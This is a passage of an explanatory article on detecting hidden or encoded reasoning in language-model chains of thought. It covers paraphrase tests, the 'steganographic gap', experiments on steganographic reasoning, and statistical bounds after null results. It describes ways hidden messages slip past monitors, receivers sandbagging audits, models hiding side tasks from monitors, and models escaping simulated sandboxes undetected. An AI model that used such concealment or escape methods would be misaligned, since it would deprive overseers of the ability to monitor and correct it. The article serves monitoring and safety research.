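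He called this a rough argument, partly because a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit. Sampling error loosens the limit further. If each copy answered 1,500 problems independently and was right 80% of the time, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. A measured difference of 1.4 points would then be consistent with a true difference of just over 4 points, which would raise the limit on h above 20 points.

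The value of r is also a guess. One reader pointed out that a paraphraser might change the wording in a reversible way. If the original model always wrote an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one, the second copy could learn the same rule with bullets. Roger had tried to prevent this by giving the paraphraser rules for standardising the text and by sampling its output at random. If the meaning of the text carried the code, r could be close to zero, and the calculation would set no useful limit. Roger acknowledged that paraphrasing would not remove such a code, though he guessed that current models had as little of this kind as of the kind that paraphrasing removes.

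He also cautioned that using a code during reinforcement learning might have helped the original model discover better open reasoning, which both copies could then learn. Paraphrasing might also reduce accuracy even if the reasoning had no hidden content, he added, by producing a style that the base model had rarely seen and could not easily imitate.

### The tests in Claude's system cards

Anthropic used the method again in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its tests of the model before release. It paraphrased 11,000 mathematics traces from reinforcement learning with a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4, using a new prompt that made it copy fewer long passages. The two trained copies then attempted each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 16 times and had very similar accuracy.

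Anthropic concluded that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its traces on mathematics tasks is probably understandable to people. This claim is narrower than the section's title, "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", but it still goes beyond what the experiment showed, because information that survives paraphrasing could be in a code that people would not recognise. The competition has only 30 problems, and each copy made 480 attempts in total. Random sampling alone could give the difference a standard error of up to about 3 points, enough to obscure a small effect.

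The traces came from an unfinished version of the model because the test was expensive to run. Anthropic expected similar results from the released version, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete and it thought a code would develop gradually.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported running the same test on Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 traces and an internal mathematics benchmark. The two copies again performed very similarly. This time Anthropic added that the likely absence of a code does not mean the model always writes down what a monitor needs to know.

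The Opus 4.6 system card had already provided evidence of such omissions. In one test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Paraphrase-and-distil could not detect this drop, because the paraphraser works only on what the model wrote.

### Why neither outcome is conclusive

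If the two copies perform equally well, the original model may have no code, but Anwar and colleagues give two other explanations. The code may have survived paraphrasing, so both copies learned it. Or neither copy may have learned it, because 10,000 examples were too few to teach a base model to write and read it. In either case, the copies could perform equally well even if the original model relied heavily on its code.

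If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged ordinary reasoning. One of Roger's published examples shows how paraphrasing can damage reasoning. The original model correctly worked out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on" before checking its work. In the paraphrase, the correct result is followed by "This is wrong."

Anwar and colleagues cite the loan-summary signals that survived paraphrasing and conclude that paraphrase-and-distil is a poor test for encoded reasoning, because every result has an explanation that undermines the conclusion the test is supposed to support. That seems too strong when several paraphrasers and base models give the same result, which would at least make a simple code in the wording less likely. But such agreement would not be evidence against a code that all the paraphrasers left in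 place.

### The steganographic gap

While paraphrase-and-distil compares two versions of a text, Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap compares how much the same text helps two readers. One is the receiver, which here is the suspected model reading its own trace, and the other is a trusted sentinel of similar ability without access to any secret code.

The auditor first chooses a task with known answers and a way to score responses. The task can be the one the model was reasoning about or a different one, such as judging whether the trace reveals a password. Each reader attempts the task with and without the trace. The earlier definition of usable information scored readers by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. Anwar and colleagues allow any score, such as accuracy, partly because such probabilities are hard to compare between models.

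As before, X is the question, Y the correct answer, Z the trace and V the set of methods a reader could use. U_V(Y|X) is the highest average score that any method in V can achieve from the question alone, and U_V(Y|X,Z) is the highest it can achieve with the trace as well. The usable information in the trace is the improvement:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X).

This cannot be negative, because V must include methods that ignore the trace. Writing I_rec for the receiver's improvement and I_sen for the sentinel's, the steganographic gap is

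Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose a model has examined a program, and the auditor asks whether the flaw is in the first or second half. Without the trace, the receiver and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The receiver improves by 40 points and the sentinel by 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this by the receiver's 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that three-quarters of the trace's benefit to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

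The gap can be negative when the sentinel is weaker than the receiver. If a trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 70% to 90% and the sentinel's from 30% to 80%, the gap is −30 points because the sentinel gains more, even though it still scores lower.

Nobody can try every method a reader might use, so the researchers estimate the best scores by prompting. They give both models the same instructions and tell them to answer immediately, so that any help has to come from the trace rather than new reasoning. In the main experiments, they sample five traces per question and ten answers per trace, then average the scores.

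### Classical security as a special case

The gap is simply related to total variation distance (TV) when the auditor must decide whether a text contains a hidden message. Suppose innocent texts and texts with messages are equally common. A reader who has not seen the text can then only guess, with an accuracy of 1/2.

Assume that the receiver can always tell the two kinds apart, so its accuracy with the text is 1 and its improvement is 1/2. Let the sentinel have unlimited computing power and know both distributions, but not the key. The best accuracy it can achieve is (1 + TV)/2, so its improvement is TV/2. The normalised gap is therefore

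1 − (TV/2)/(1/2) = 1 − TV.

If TV is 0.1, the normalised gap is 0.9. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when TV is zero, which means the scheme is perfectly secure and a detector that reads only the text is useless. By Pinsker's inequality, a scheme with a relative entropy of at most ε nats has a normalised gap of at least 1 − √(ε/2).

The receiver's perfect score is a strong assumption. Someone with the key can usually decode an innocent text too, and will get a meaningless string of bits. To recognise a real message, the receiver would need an agreed mark inside it, such as a fixed opening sequence long enough to almost never appear by chance.

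### Coin flips with matched and unmatched sentinels

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on models that tracked a coin through a series of flips. One model reasoned in ordinary words. A second used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A third used those code words and also "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model served as the receiver or the sentinel, and the auditing task was to name the coin's final side.

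| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Receiver's improvement (points) | Sentinel's improvement (points) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 52 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Four words | Two words | 52 | 37 | 0.29 |
| Two words | None | 50 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Two words | Two words | 50 | 48 | about 0 |
| None | None | 35 | 34 | 0.01 |

The gap was close to zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model, even when that model had all four code words. It was largest when the sentinel had none of the receiver's four code words. But the number of missing code words does not predict the gap. The sentinels in the second and third rows each lacked two of the receiver's code words, yet the gap was 0.29 in one case and 0.70 in the other. This may be because a sentinel that has "Sun" and "Moon" can infer the meanings of "East" and "West" from context.

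The 52-point improvement is slightly more than the definition allows. On a question with two possible answers, always guessing the more common one is right at least half the time, so a trace can add at most 50 points to the best possible accuracy. The prompted model must have done slightly worse than this guessing strategy when it had no trace.

Giving the sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap. When ordinary Qwen models reasoned longer about traces written with two code words, they worked out the code more often and gained more from the traces. A gap can therefore depend on how long the sentinel reasons as well as on its knowledge.

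### Six hidden signals in loan summaries

The researchers also measured the gap for the six nationality signals in their loan summaries. The receiver was right every time. The sentinel learned to make decisions from 1,500 summaries without hidden signals, and was right 68% of the time on other summaries without them. The openly stated finances allow about 70% accuracy, so a perfect hidden signal should produce a gap of about 30 points.

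| Hidden signal | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 48% | 52 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 66% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% | 27 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 52% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 72% | 28 |

All six gaps were positive, including those for the two signals carried in the meaning, which paraphrasing had left almost intact. The two largest gaps had different causes. Summaries with the heading signal were long and full of cautious language, unlike the short lists the sentinel was trained on, and it responded by accepting every application. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so most of the excess gap had come from the unfamiliar style.

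Rewriting did not help with the sceptical memos, which included invented concerns about matters not in the application, such as credit history and collateral. The receiver had learned to treat these concerns as a signal, but they misled the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues therefore consider the gap of nearly 50 points genuine.

The experiment's conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers knew that nationality mattered and chose a task that depended on it. An auditor who tested whether the summaries helped readers estimate the applicant's income would probably have found no gap.

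### Codes that any capable reader can use

A model can use a code without producing a gap. In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for writing positive summaries about Welsh applicants and negative ones about English applicants, and penalised it for naming an applicant's nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy on loan decisions, above the 70% possible from the finances alone, so it was using the tone of its summaries to pass on the decision.

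The sentinel, which was the same model before this training, could use the tone just as well. It also reached 88% accuracy from the summaries, and it improved by about twice as much as the receiver, giving a normalised gap of −1. Both models could tell from the tone which decision to make, but neither could infer the applicant's nationality from it, and the summaries didn't help either model when the researchers asked for the nationality instead.

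Under the researchers' definition, this is an open code, not steganography. They note that Farquhar and colleagues, whose experiment inspired this one, trained their model for much longer. That model eventually switched from tone to a private code, and a gap appeared.

The test measures whether another reader can benefit from the information, so a zero gap does not show that a monitor would recognise it as a concealed signal. For example, the sentinel could use the tone to predict the decision, while a person reading one negative summary might see nothing unusual in it.

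The choice of task matters for the same reason. The researchers encoded traces in ROT-13, which leaves numbers unchanged. On mathematics and science questions, the normalised gap was at most about 0.15, even with every word encoded, because the sentinel could still use the numbers. They then inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces and tested whether the sentinel could identify which traces contained them. On that task, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more words.

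### A message that needs a missing fact

Anwar and colleagues prove that the gap can be zero even when a trace contains a hidden message. In one of their constructions, the message is useful only when combined with a fact that the auditor leaves out of the test.

Suppose a program has a flaw in either function A or function B, with equal probability. The model's instructions also include a session number, which is odd or even with equal probability and has nothing to do with the flaw. The model knows both facts. It chooses a word according to this rule:

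| Flaw | Session number | Word |
|---|---|---|
| A | Even | Oak |
| A | Odd | Elm |
| B | Even | Elm |
| B | Odd | Oak |

It then encrypts the word with a secret, random key bit, writing the chosen word if the bit is 0 and the other word if the bit is 1. The rest of the trace is ordinary text. We assume the receiver and the sentinel interpret ordinary text equally well and differ only in that the receiver has the key.

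Now suppose the auditor removes session numbers before running the test and asks both readers where the flaw is. The receiver can decrypt the word "oak". But "oak" appears in the table once with a flaw in A and once with a flaw in B, and both cases are equally likely, so the receiver learns nothing about the flaw from the word. The sentinel learns nothing from it either, and both get the same help from the rest of the trace, so the gap is zero.

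If the auditor restores the session number, the receiver can combine "oak" with "even" to locate the flaw in A, and it is now always right. For the sentinel, "oak" and "elm" are equally likely whatever the flaw and session number, because the key bit is random. If the rest of the trace doesn't help, the sentinel is right half the time and the gap is 50 points. More generally, the gap is 1 − γ, where γ is the accuracy the sentinel can reach from the ordinary text and the restored fact.

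More data would not help, because the gap without the session number really is zero. To find the message, the auditor has to reproduce the conditions in which the receiver would use it. Anwar and colleagues warn that the missing fact could be the model's belief about whether it is being tested. If the model browses the web or uses other software, the missing fact could be almost anything it encounters there.

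### A message irrelevant to every test

The other proof concerns an auditor who uses K tasks, with answers Y₁ to Y_K, where K can be any finite number. The sender tosses a fair coin that is unrelated to the prompt and all K answers, encrypts the result with a secret key and hides it in an otherwise ordinary trace.

The result of the toss is unrelated to the answer to any of the K tasks, so the receiver gains nothing by decoding it. The sentinel gains nothing from the encrypted version, and both benefit equally from the ordinary text. The gap is therefore zero on all K tasks.

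A further task could ask for the result of the toss. The receiver decodes it and is always right, whereas the sentinel can only guess. Both would be right half the time without the trace, so the trace raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 points and the sentinel's by none. The auditor could include this task in the next set of tests, but no finite set of tasks can catch every message, because the sender could then toss another coin that is unrelated to all K + 1 answers.

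Such a message could still matter after the test. Another copy of the model might use the toss to choose which of two servers to contact the next day. The message could also be harmless, like a watermark, which would produce no gap on any task about the text's subject.

Adding tasks still helps the auditor. A message produces no gap only if it helps with none of the tasks in the set beyond what the ordinary text already provides, so each new task can reduce the number of such messages but never increase it. Anwar and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that match particular dangers, such as revealing a password or coordinating a forbidden action. They also suggest looking for methods that don't require choosing a task, such as hiding parts of a trace and comparing how well the two readers can fill them in.

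The size of the gap depends more on how useful the hidden bits are for the task than on how many there are. Irrelevant bits produce no gap, however numerous, and a single bit can produce a large one if it settles the answer. Anwar and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the measure is most sensitive to messages that affect a dangerous task.

### Receivers that underperform

Even with the right task, a receiver could hide its advantage by sandbagging, or deliberately giving worse answers. This would lower its measured improvement and shrink the gap. The risk grows as models get better at recognising tests.

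Anwar and colleagues reply that sandbagging is harder here than in an ordinary test. A model that seemed to gain nothing from its own reasoning would look suspicious, so it would have to match the sentinel's improvement, which it could do only if it knew how good the sentinel was. In the coin experiment, one sentinel gained 4 points from the four-word traces and another gained 37. A receiver that answered as if it had gained 4 points would match the first sentinel but fall 33 points short of the second. The auditor can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels at once.

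This defence is weaker when the auditing task differs from the original one. If the tasks are the same, the developer knows how often the model reached the right answer after writing its trace, and can notice if the trace suddenly stops helping the same model. There may be no such record for a question like "What password does this trace contain?", so a model that pretended not to know would look much like one that had hidden nothing. A negative gap would not be conclusive either, because open codes and weak sentinels can also produce one.

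A reader can also underperform unintentionally if the prompts fail to bring out its full ability. The auditor may then miss a real message if the receiver underperforms, or see a message where there is none if the sentinel does, as partly happened with the unfamiliar loan summaries. Anwar and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the readers or taking the best of several attempts to get closer to their true abilities.

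### Sentinels that are too weak or too similar

A gap can also appear just because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message. The answer Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver and sentinel both see a number equal to Y plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the number is above 1/2 is right about 69% of the time. A sentinel that can only answer 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, even though a slightly better reader could use everything in the number.

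The researchers reply that such a gap correctly shows that the sentinel is unsuitable as a monitor. They recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists with the most capable ones, a code becomes a more likely explanation.

If the gap disappears with a stronger sentinel, an auditor learns that this sentinel could read the trace, but not that the trace was never in code. The coin models did use code words, yet the gap shrank when the sentinels had more time to work them out. For the most capable models, there may also be no trusted sentinel of equal ability. Anwar and colleagues suggest fixing the sentinel at the level of a human reader, which would at least measure how much useful information people cannot get from the text.

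A sentinel that is too closely related to the receiver has the opposite problem, because it may understand the code. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters while writing programs with a concealed backdoor, then tested whether other models could find the input that triggered the backdoor. The gap grew as they increased the receiver's training examples from 2,000 to 6,000, but it was smaller with GPT-4.1 as the sentinel than with the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may find the same ciphers easier to read, although GPT-5 may also have done worse because of stricter safeguards.

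## How hard it is for models to reason in hidden form

Paraphrasing can leave a hidden message intact, and the steganographic gap can be zero even when a trace contains one. Another approach is to start from what the model can do, and to treat a trace with no sign of a harmful task as evidence that the model did not perform it.

### The argument from inability

Suppose a model is repairing a spreadsheet, and its developer worries that it is also planning to copy itself to an outside server. Its trace discusses only the spreadsheet. The developer can conclude that the model made no such plan if four premises hold:

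1. The plan takes so many steps that the model cannot work it out without writing.
2. The developer sees everything the model writes and can later reread, including notes it leaves in files.
3. The developer would notice the planning if the model wrote it openly or in illegible text.
4. The model cannot do the planning in text that appears to be about the spreadsheet.

This argument does not require a collection of innocent traces or a search for a key. Proofs that secure hiding schemes exist do not refute it, because those schemes carry a finished message and the argument concerns reasoning that is still in progress. For the same reason, the argument cannot rule out hidden messages, such as a password the model has read and passes on.

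The premises concern a particular model and a particular kind of task, so developers have to test them by experiment. Schulz and colleagues focus on whether models can learn steganographic reasoning, which they consider essentially the only thing the argument has to rule out.

### Hiding a result and hiding the working

The experiments used three kinds of test. In each, the model recorded the running state of a side task in its answer. The same answer also had to respond to an ordinary request, except in the tests of illegible reasoning. The prompt supplied the side task's values in the tests of hidden messaging, and the model had to compute them in the other two kinds.

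The researchers switched off the chain of thought and had the models do all this in their visible answers. Models control their answers better than their chains of thought, so a failure would point to a lack of ability, not just of control.

In one side task, the model had to keep a running total and report its remainder when divided by two or three. In the other, a shell game, it had to follow a ball that started under one of five cups through a series of moves. A Transformer can do the first task silently, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, it can follow the ball silently for only a limited number of moves.

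The researchers also measured how often each model got the side task right when it had to answer immediately, to find out whether the written values helped. Only accuracy above this no-reasoning baseline would show that the model had used the text to compute. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

Eight leading models first received a description of a hiding scheme and some worked examples. Several could accurately hide ten supplied values in answers that looked innocent. When the models had to compute the values themselves, essentially none was both accurate and inconspicuous. They recorded the first few values correctly and did no better than chance on the rest. In the shell game, no model beat its own baseline with steganographic reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 beat its baseline with illegible reasoning.

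Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned illegible reasoning almost at once and hidden messaging in about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps, its steganographic reasoning was only 69% accurate on a task with five binary values. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%.

Such a failure could simply mean that the model never happened to produce the right behaviour, so training had nothing to reward. The researchers therefore also trained models directly on correct examples. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy.

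| Model | Running total, messaging | Running total, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
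| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Models learned illegible reasoning within 200 steps in every case. They learned steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven combinations, taking 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence, because those runs lasted only twice as long as messaging had needed and most of the successful runs needed more than that.

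Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the network has to do several things at once. To write a single token, it may have to decode the last value, compute the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer to an unrelated question. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

### The cover task that made hiding easy

The results differed when the ordinary request was the packing problem described earlier, where the model could use arbitrary choices to record the side task without making the answer worse.

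Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 tracked 24 steps this way without an error. It got the side task right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. Chance was 50%. The other eight models failed. Reinforcement learning brought the small Qwen model from chance to 100% accuracy on nine steps within about twenty training steps.

That training rewarded every correctly recorded value, whereas ordinary training more often rewards only the outcome. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the small model learned nothing in the time allowed. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was answering perfectly by step 30, and it had also begun recording every intermediate value correctly, even though this was not rewarded. This shows that rewarding only the final answer can be enough to make a model use a hiding scheme described in its prompt, but not that a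 model would invent one.

Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of AI agents at work contain many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. The argument that models are unable to reason in hidden form may therefore be weaker for an agent's coding session than for a short mathematical proof.

### Checking that the models used what they wrote

To check that the models were not merely copying silently computed values into the text, the researchers changed one recorded value and let the model continue. In most of the successful runs, the error carried through to the later values.

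Two models, Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B, instead produced values that matched neither the original record nor the altered one. None of the trained models recovered the correct values when the change came after the first three or four steps. When it came earlier, some did, presumably by recomputing the values silently. The failing runs had never got past the same three or four steps.

The researchers call this "good, but not conclusive" evidence. The model would not have written the altered record itself, so the test shows only which source the model follows when its record and its silent computation differ, not how much it relies on the record when they match.

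They consider their results an upper limit on what models would do unprompted, because they told or trained the models to hide their reasoning and used side tasks far simpler than planning an escape. However, an easier hiding scheme that works with any text may exist. They also applied their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, and only the more capable models succeeded. The results are therefore much better evidence about mid-sized models in 2026 than about the most capable ones.

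### A test of 34 models

*NEST* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by prompting 34 models, from older generations to the frontier of the time, on five datasets. In one comparison, models wrote meaningless filler before answering. Filler gives a model extra computing time but no place to record intermediate results, so steganographic reasoning should outperform it if it works.

Hidden reasoning did worse than filler in every comparison. Yet some of the same models could hide numbers they were given. In a test with four-digit numbers, Claude Opus 4.5 hid 92% of the individual numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. With eight single digits, it was right every time. The text had enough room for the numbers, so the difficulty was in computing and hiding at the same time.

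An earlier study, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, found that models could not pass even short messages unnoticed without extra help, such as a private scratchpad or an agreed code. In its best result for reasoning, models tracked a two-valued variable through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated that test and concluded that the small improvement the study had reported probably did not come from steganographic reasoning.

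### Models that will not show what they can do

A model may fail such a test because it refuses to take part. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting experiments for this reason. In *NEST*, GPT-5.2 explicitly refused the instruction but still produced a partly valid hidden encoding in 6 of 644 trials. A low score may therefore reflect inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

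*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani et al., 2026) proposes using transfer learning, the effect that learning one task has on learning another, to test whether a model can reason in hidden form. In principle, these effects could reveal a skill that a model does not display when asked. Any such test has to separate the specific skill from general ability, since a stronger model may learn almost everything faster.

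### Training against monitors

Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this may be because such reasoning is hard to learn, because models have too little control over their chains of thought, or because current training puts little pressure on them to hide anything.

Experiments that apply such pressure have so far produced simpler behaviour. Skaf and colleagues (2025) penalised models for using certain words in their reasoning. The models learned to replace those words, and also replaced related words that did not appear in training. But they still solved the tasks in the same way, and a reader could follow the reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training against a monitor taught a model to obscure the reasoning the monitor penalised, but they did not show that the model needed that reasoning to compute its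 answer.

Both experiments are consistent with the claim that steganographic reasoning is hard, but they cast doubt on the premise that an auditor would notice ordinary reasoning. A monitor that searched only for the penalised words would find none and miss reasoning that the model had written in nearly plain language.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded the chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

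### Control over the reasoning text

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave developers another reason for confidence. The researchers told 13 reasoning models to change how they wrote their chains of thought, for instance by using only lower-case letters or avoiding a certain word. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Some noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued to do so.

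The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, found that models follow such instructions better in their answers than in their chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time in its chain of thought with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold during one open model's reinforcement learning. The newest models at the time showed little change. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3% of its traces at 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

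The later OpenAI study by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found instead that reinforcement learning can increase control, and so can training on model-generated text. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the training details. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep control low.

Tests that the UK AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) support the same conclusion. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

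Omitting a topic is much easier than reasoning about it in disguise, so these results do not show that models can now reason in disguise. But the models in Schulz and colleagues' experiments wrote in their visible answers, which they control better than their chains of thought. To reason steganographically in its chain of thought, a model would need both the ability those experiments measured and enough control over what it writes there, and the lack of control is becoming less of an obstacle.

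### Reasoning without writing

The premise that a model needs to write out its reasoning has weakened faster. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

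Part of the cause is the link Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found between predicting text well and reasoning silently. They conclude that silent reasoning and control, though imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, together point to models that are harder to monitor. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Draganover urges all leading laboratories to publish how perplexity relates to silent reasoning in their own models.

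Architecture also affects how many steps a model can take before it has to write anything. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly, and each loop adds steps. In OpenAI's tests, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

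### Why silent reasoning matters even if nothing is hidden

According to the argument from inability, a clean trace, meaning one in which a monitor finds no sign of a task, is evidence that the model didn't do the task. That evidence is weaker the more often a model that did the task would leave a clean trace. Suppose a model plans something harmful in 1% of its runs and always has to write the plan down. If the monitor misses 5% of written plans, the chance that a run with a clean trace involved a plan is about 0.05%.

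Suppose the model can make half of these plans silently. A run with a plan then leaves a clean trace about 52.5% of the time, and the chance of a plan behind a clean trace rises to about 0.5%. If the model can make every plan silently, the chance is 1%, the same as before anyone read the trace. The model hides no message in any of these cases, so a perfect detector of hidden messages would not change these figures.

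Being able to reason silently for longer also makes it easier for a model to hide the rest of its reasoning. Suppose a model splits a two-hour problem into equal parts, solves each part silently, and hides the result in its text for use in the next part. A model that can solve 6 minutes' worth at a time needs to hide 19 results, while one that can solve 40 minutes' worth needs to hide only two. If each result is passed on successfully 80% of the time, the chance that all of them are rises from about 1% to 64%. Real problems rarely divide so evenly, but the example shows how silent reasoning could make steganographic reasoning more like hidden messaging, which models already learn readily.

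The experiments also become harder to run as models improve. Schulz and colleagues learned little from the simplest side task in their prompting tests because the models already solved it almost perfectly without writing out their reasoning. Researchers will need harder tasks to tell whether a stronger model is using its text, and a safety argument based on last year's no-reasoning baseline may no longer apply.

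Developers could rely more on what a model does than on what it writes, but monitors of actions have also become less effective. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox the institute used, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

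Training might also make chains of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports the results of rewarding models for writing chains of thought that carry more information about their own final output. This improved monitorability in all three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage. The reward, mutual information, counts information in a private code as much as information in plain English, although the monitors did benefit in these tests. The method also does not remove the model's ability to reason silently, so a developer using the argument from inability would still have to show that the model could not do the task without writing out its reasoning.

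## What a negative finding supports

Most published tests for hidden messages in model reasoning have found none, but this doesn't rule them out. Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet caused any complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, point out that zero complications in n patients is still compatible with a risk of up to about 3/n, or about 3% after 100 operations.

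### Zero alarms in ten thousand traces

The 3 in 3/n comes from the chance of seeing no events. If each of n independent cases has a probability r of producing an event, that chance is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). It falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If r were higher than 3/n, at least one event would appear more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on r.

A detector also misses some messages. Suppose a share r of traces carry a message and the detector has power p. Each trace then sets off a true alarm with probability r × p, so after n traces and no alarms

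r ≤ 3 / (n × p).

With 10,000 independent traces and 80% power, the bound is 3/8,000, or about 0.04%. At most about one trace in 2,700 carries a message.

False alarms do not loosen this bound, but they make it unlikely that a test will flag nothing. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 of 10,000 innocent traces. An auditor who investigates those alarms and dismisses them all can still use the formula, but p must then be the probability that the detector flags a real message and the investigation recognises it.

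At 5% power, the same 10,000 traces give a bound of 0.6%. At 0.03% power, the bound is 100%, so every trace could carry a message. If the test's power against the scheme in use is unknown, it could be zero, so the test sets no limit.

### Planting known messages

To estimate a detector's power, auditors take traces like the ones they want to check, hide random messages in some of them with a known scheme, run the detector on the mixture and count how many of the hidden messages it catches. This estimate has its own sampling error. If the detector catches 80 of 100, the 95% lower limit on its power is about 72%, which raises the bound from 3/8,000 to 3/7,200. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so auditors can be at least 90% confident in the combined result.

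A detector's average detection rate over several schemes can hide a scheme that it rarely detects. *STEGOGUARD-LM* planted messages in 104 model-written texts in three ways. The first split the most likely next tokens into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, and chose each token from the half that matched the next bit of the message. The second swapped synonyms, and the third inserted invisible Unicode characters. At its strict setting, the detector flagged half of all the texts with messages and one of the 104 clean texts. The last column below shows the bounds that a detector with the same power would give after 10,000 traces and no alarms.

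| Hiding method | Messages caught | Upper bound on the share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice | 51 of 104 | 0.06% |
| Synonyms | 1 of 104 | 3% |
| Invisible characters | 104 of 104 | 0.03% |
| All three together | 156 of 312 | 0.06% |

The pooled figure is correct only if senders use the three methods equally often. Even the 3% bound for synonyms is optimistic. The detector caught one of 104 synonym texts, which is compatible with a power as low as 0.05%, and that power would raise the bound to about 60%. The detector also flagged synonym texts no more often than clean ones, so a negative result is not evidence against a synonym code.

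### How much a silent test should change a belief

An auditor may instead want the probability that a particular trace carries a message. After a silent test, that probability is

prior × (1 − power) / [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)],

where the prior is the auditor's probability before the test. Start from a prior of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the power is 80%, silence lowers the probability to 0.02/0.911, or about 2%. If the power is 5%, it falls only to about 9.6%.

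*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no events should base their prior on what they already know and say so, because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. For example, with no alarms in 10,000 traces at 80% power, the 95% upper limit on the share of traces with messages is about 0.037% under the uniform prior and about 0.024% under the Jeffreys prior, both common neutral choices.

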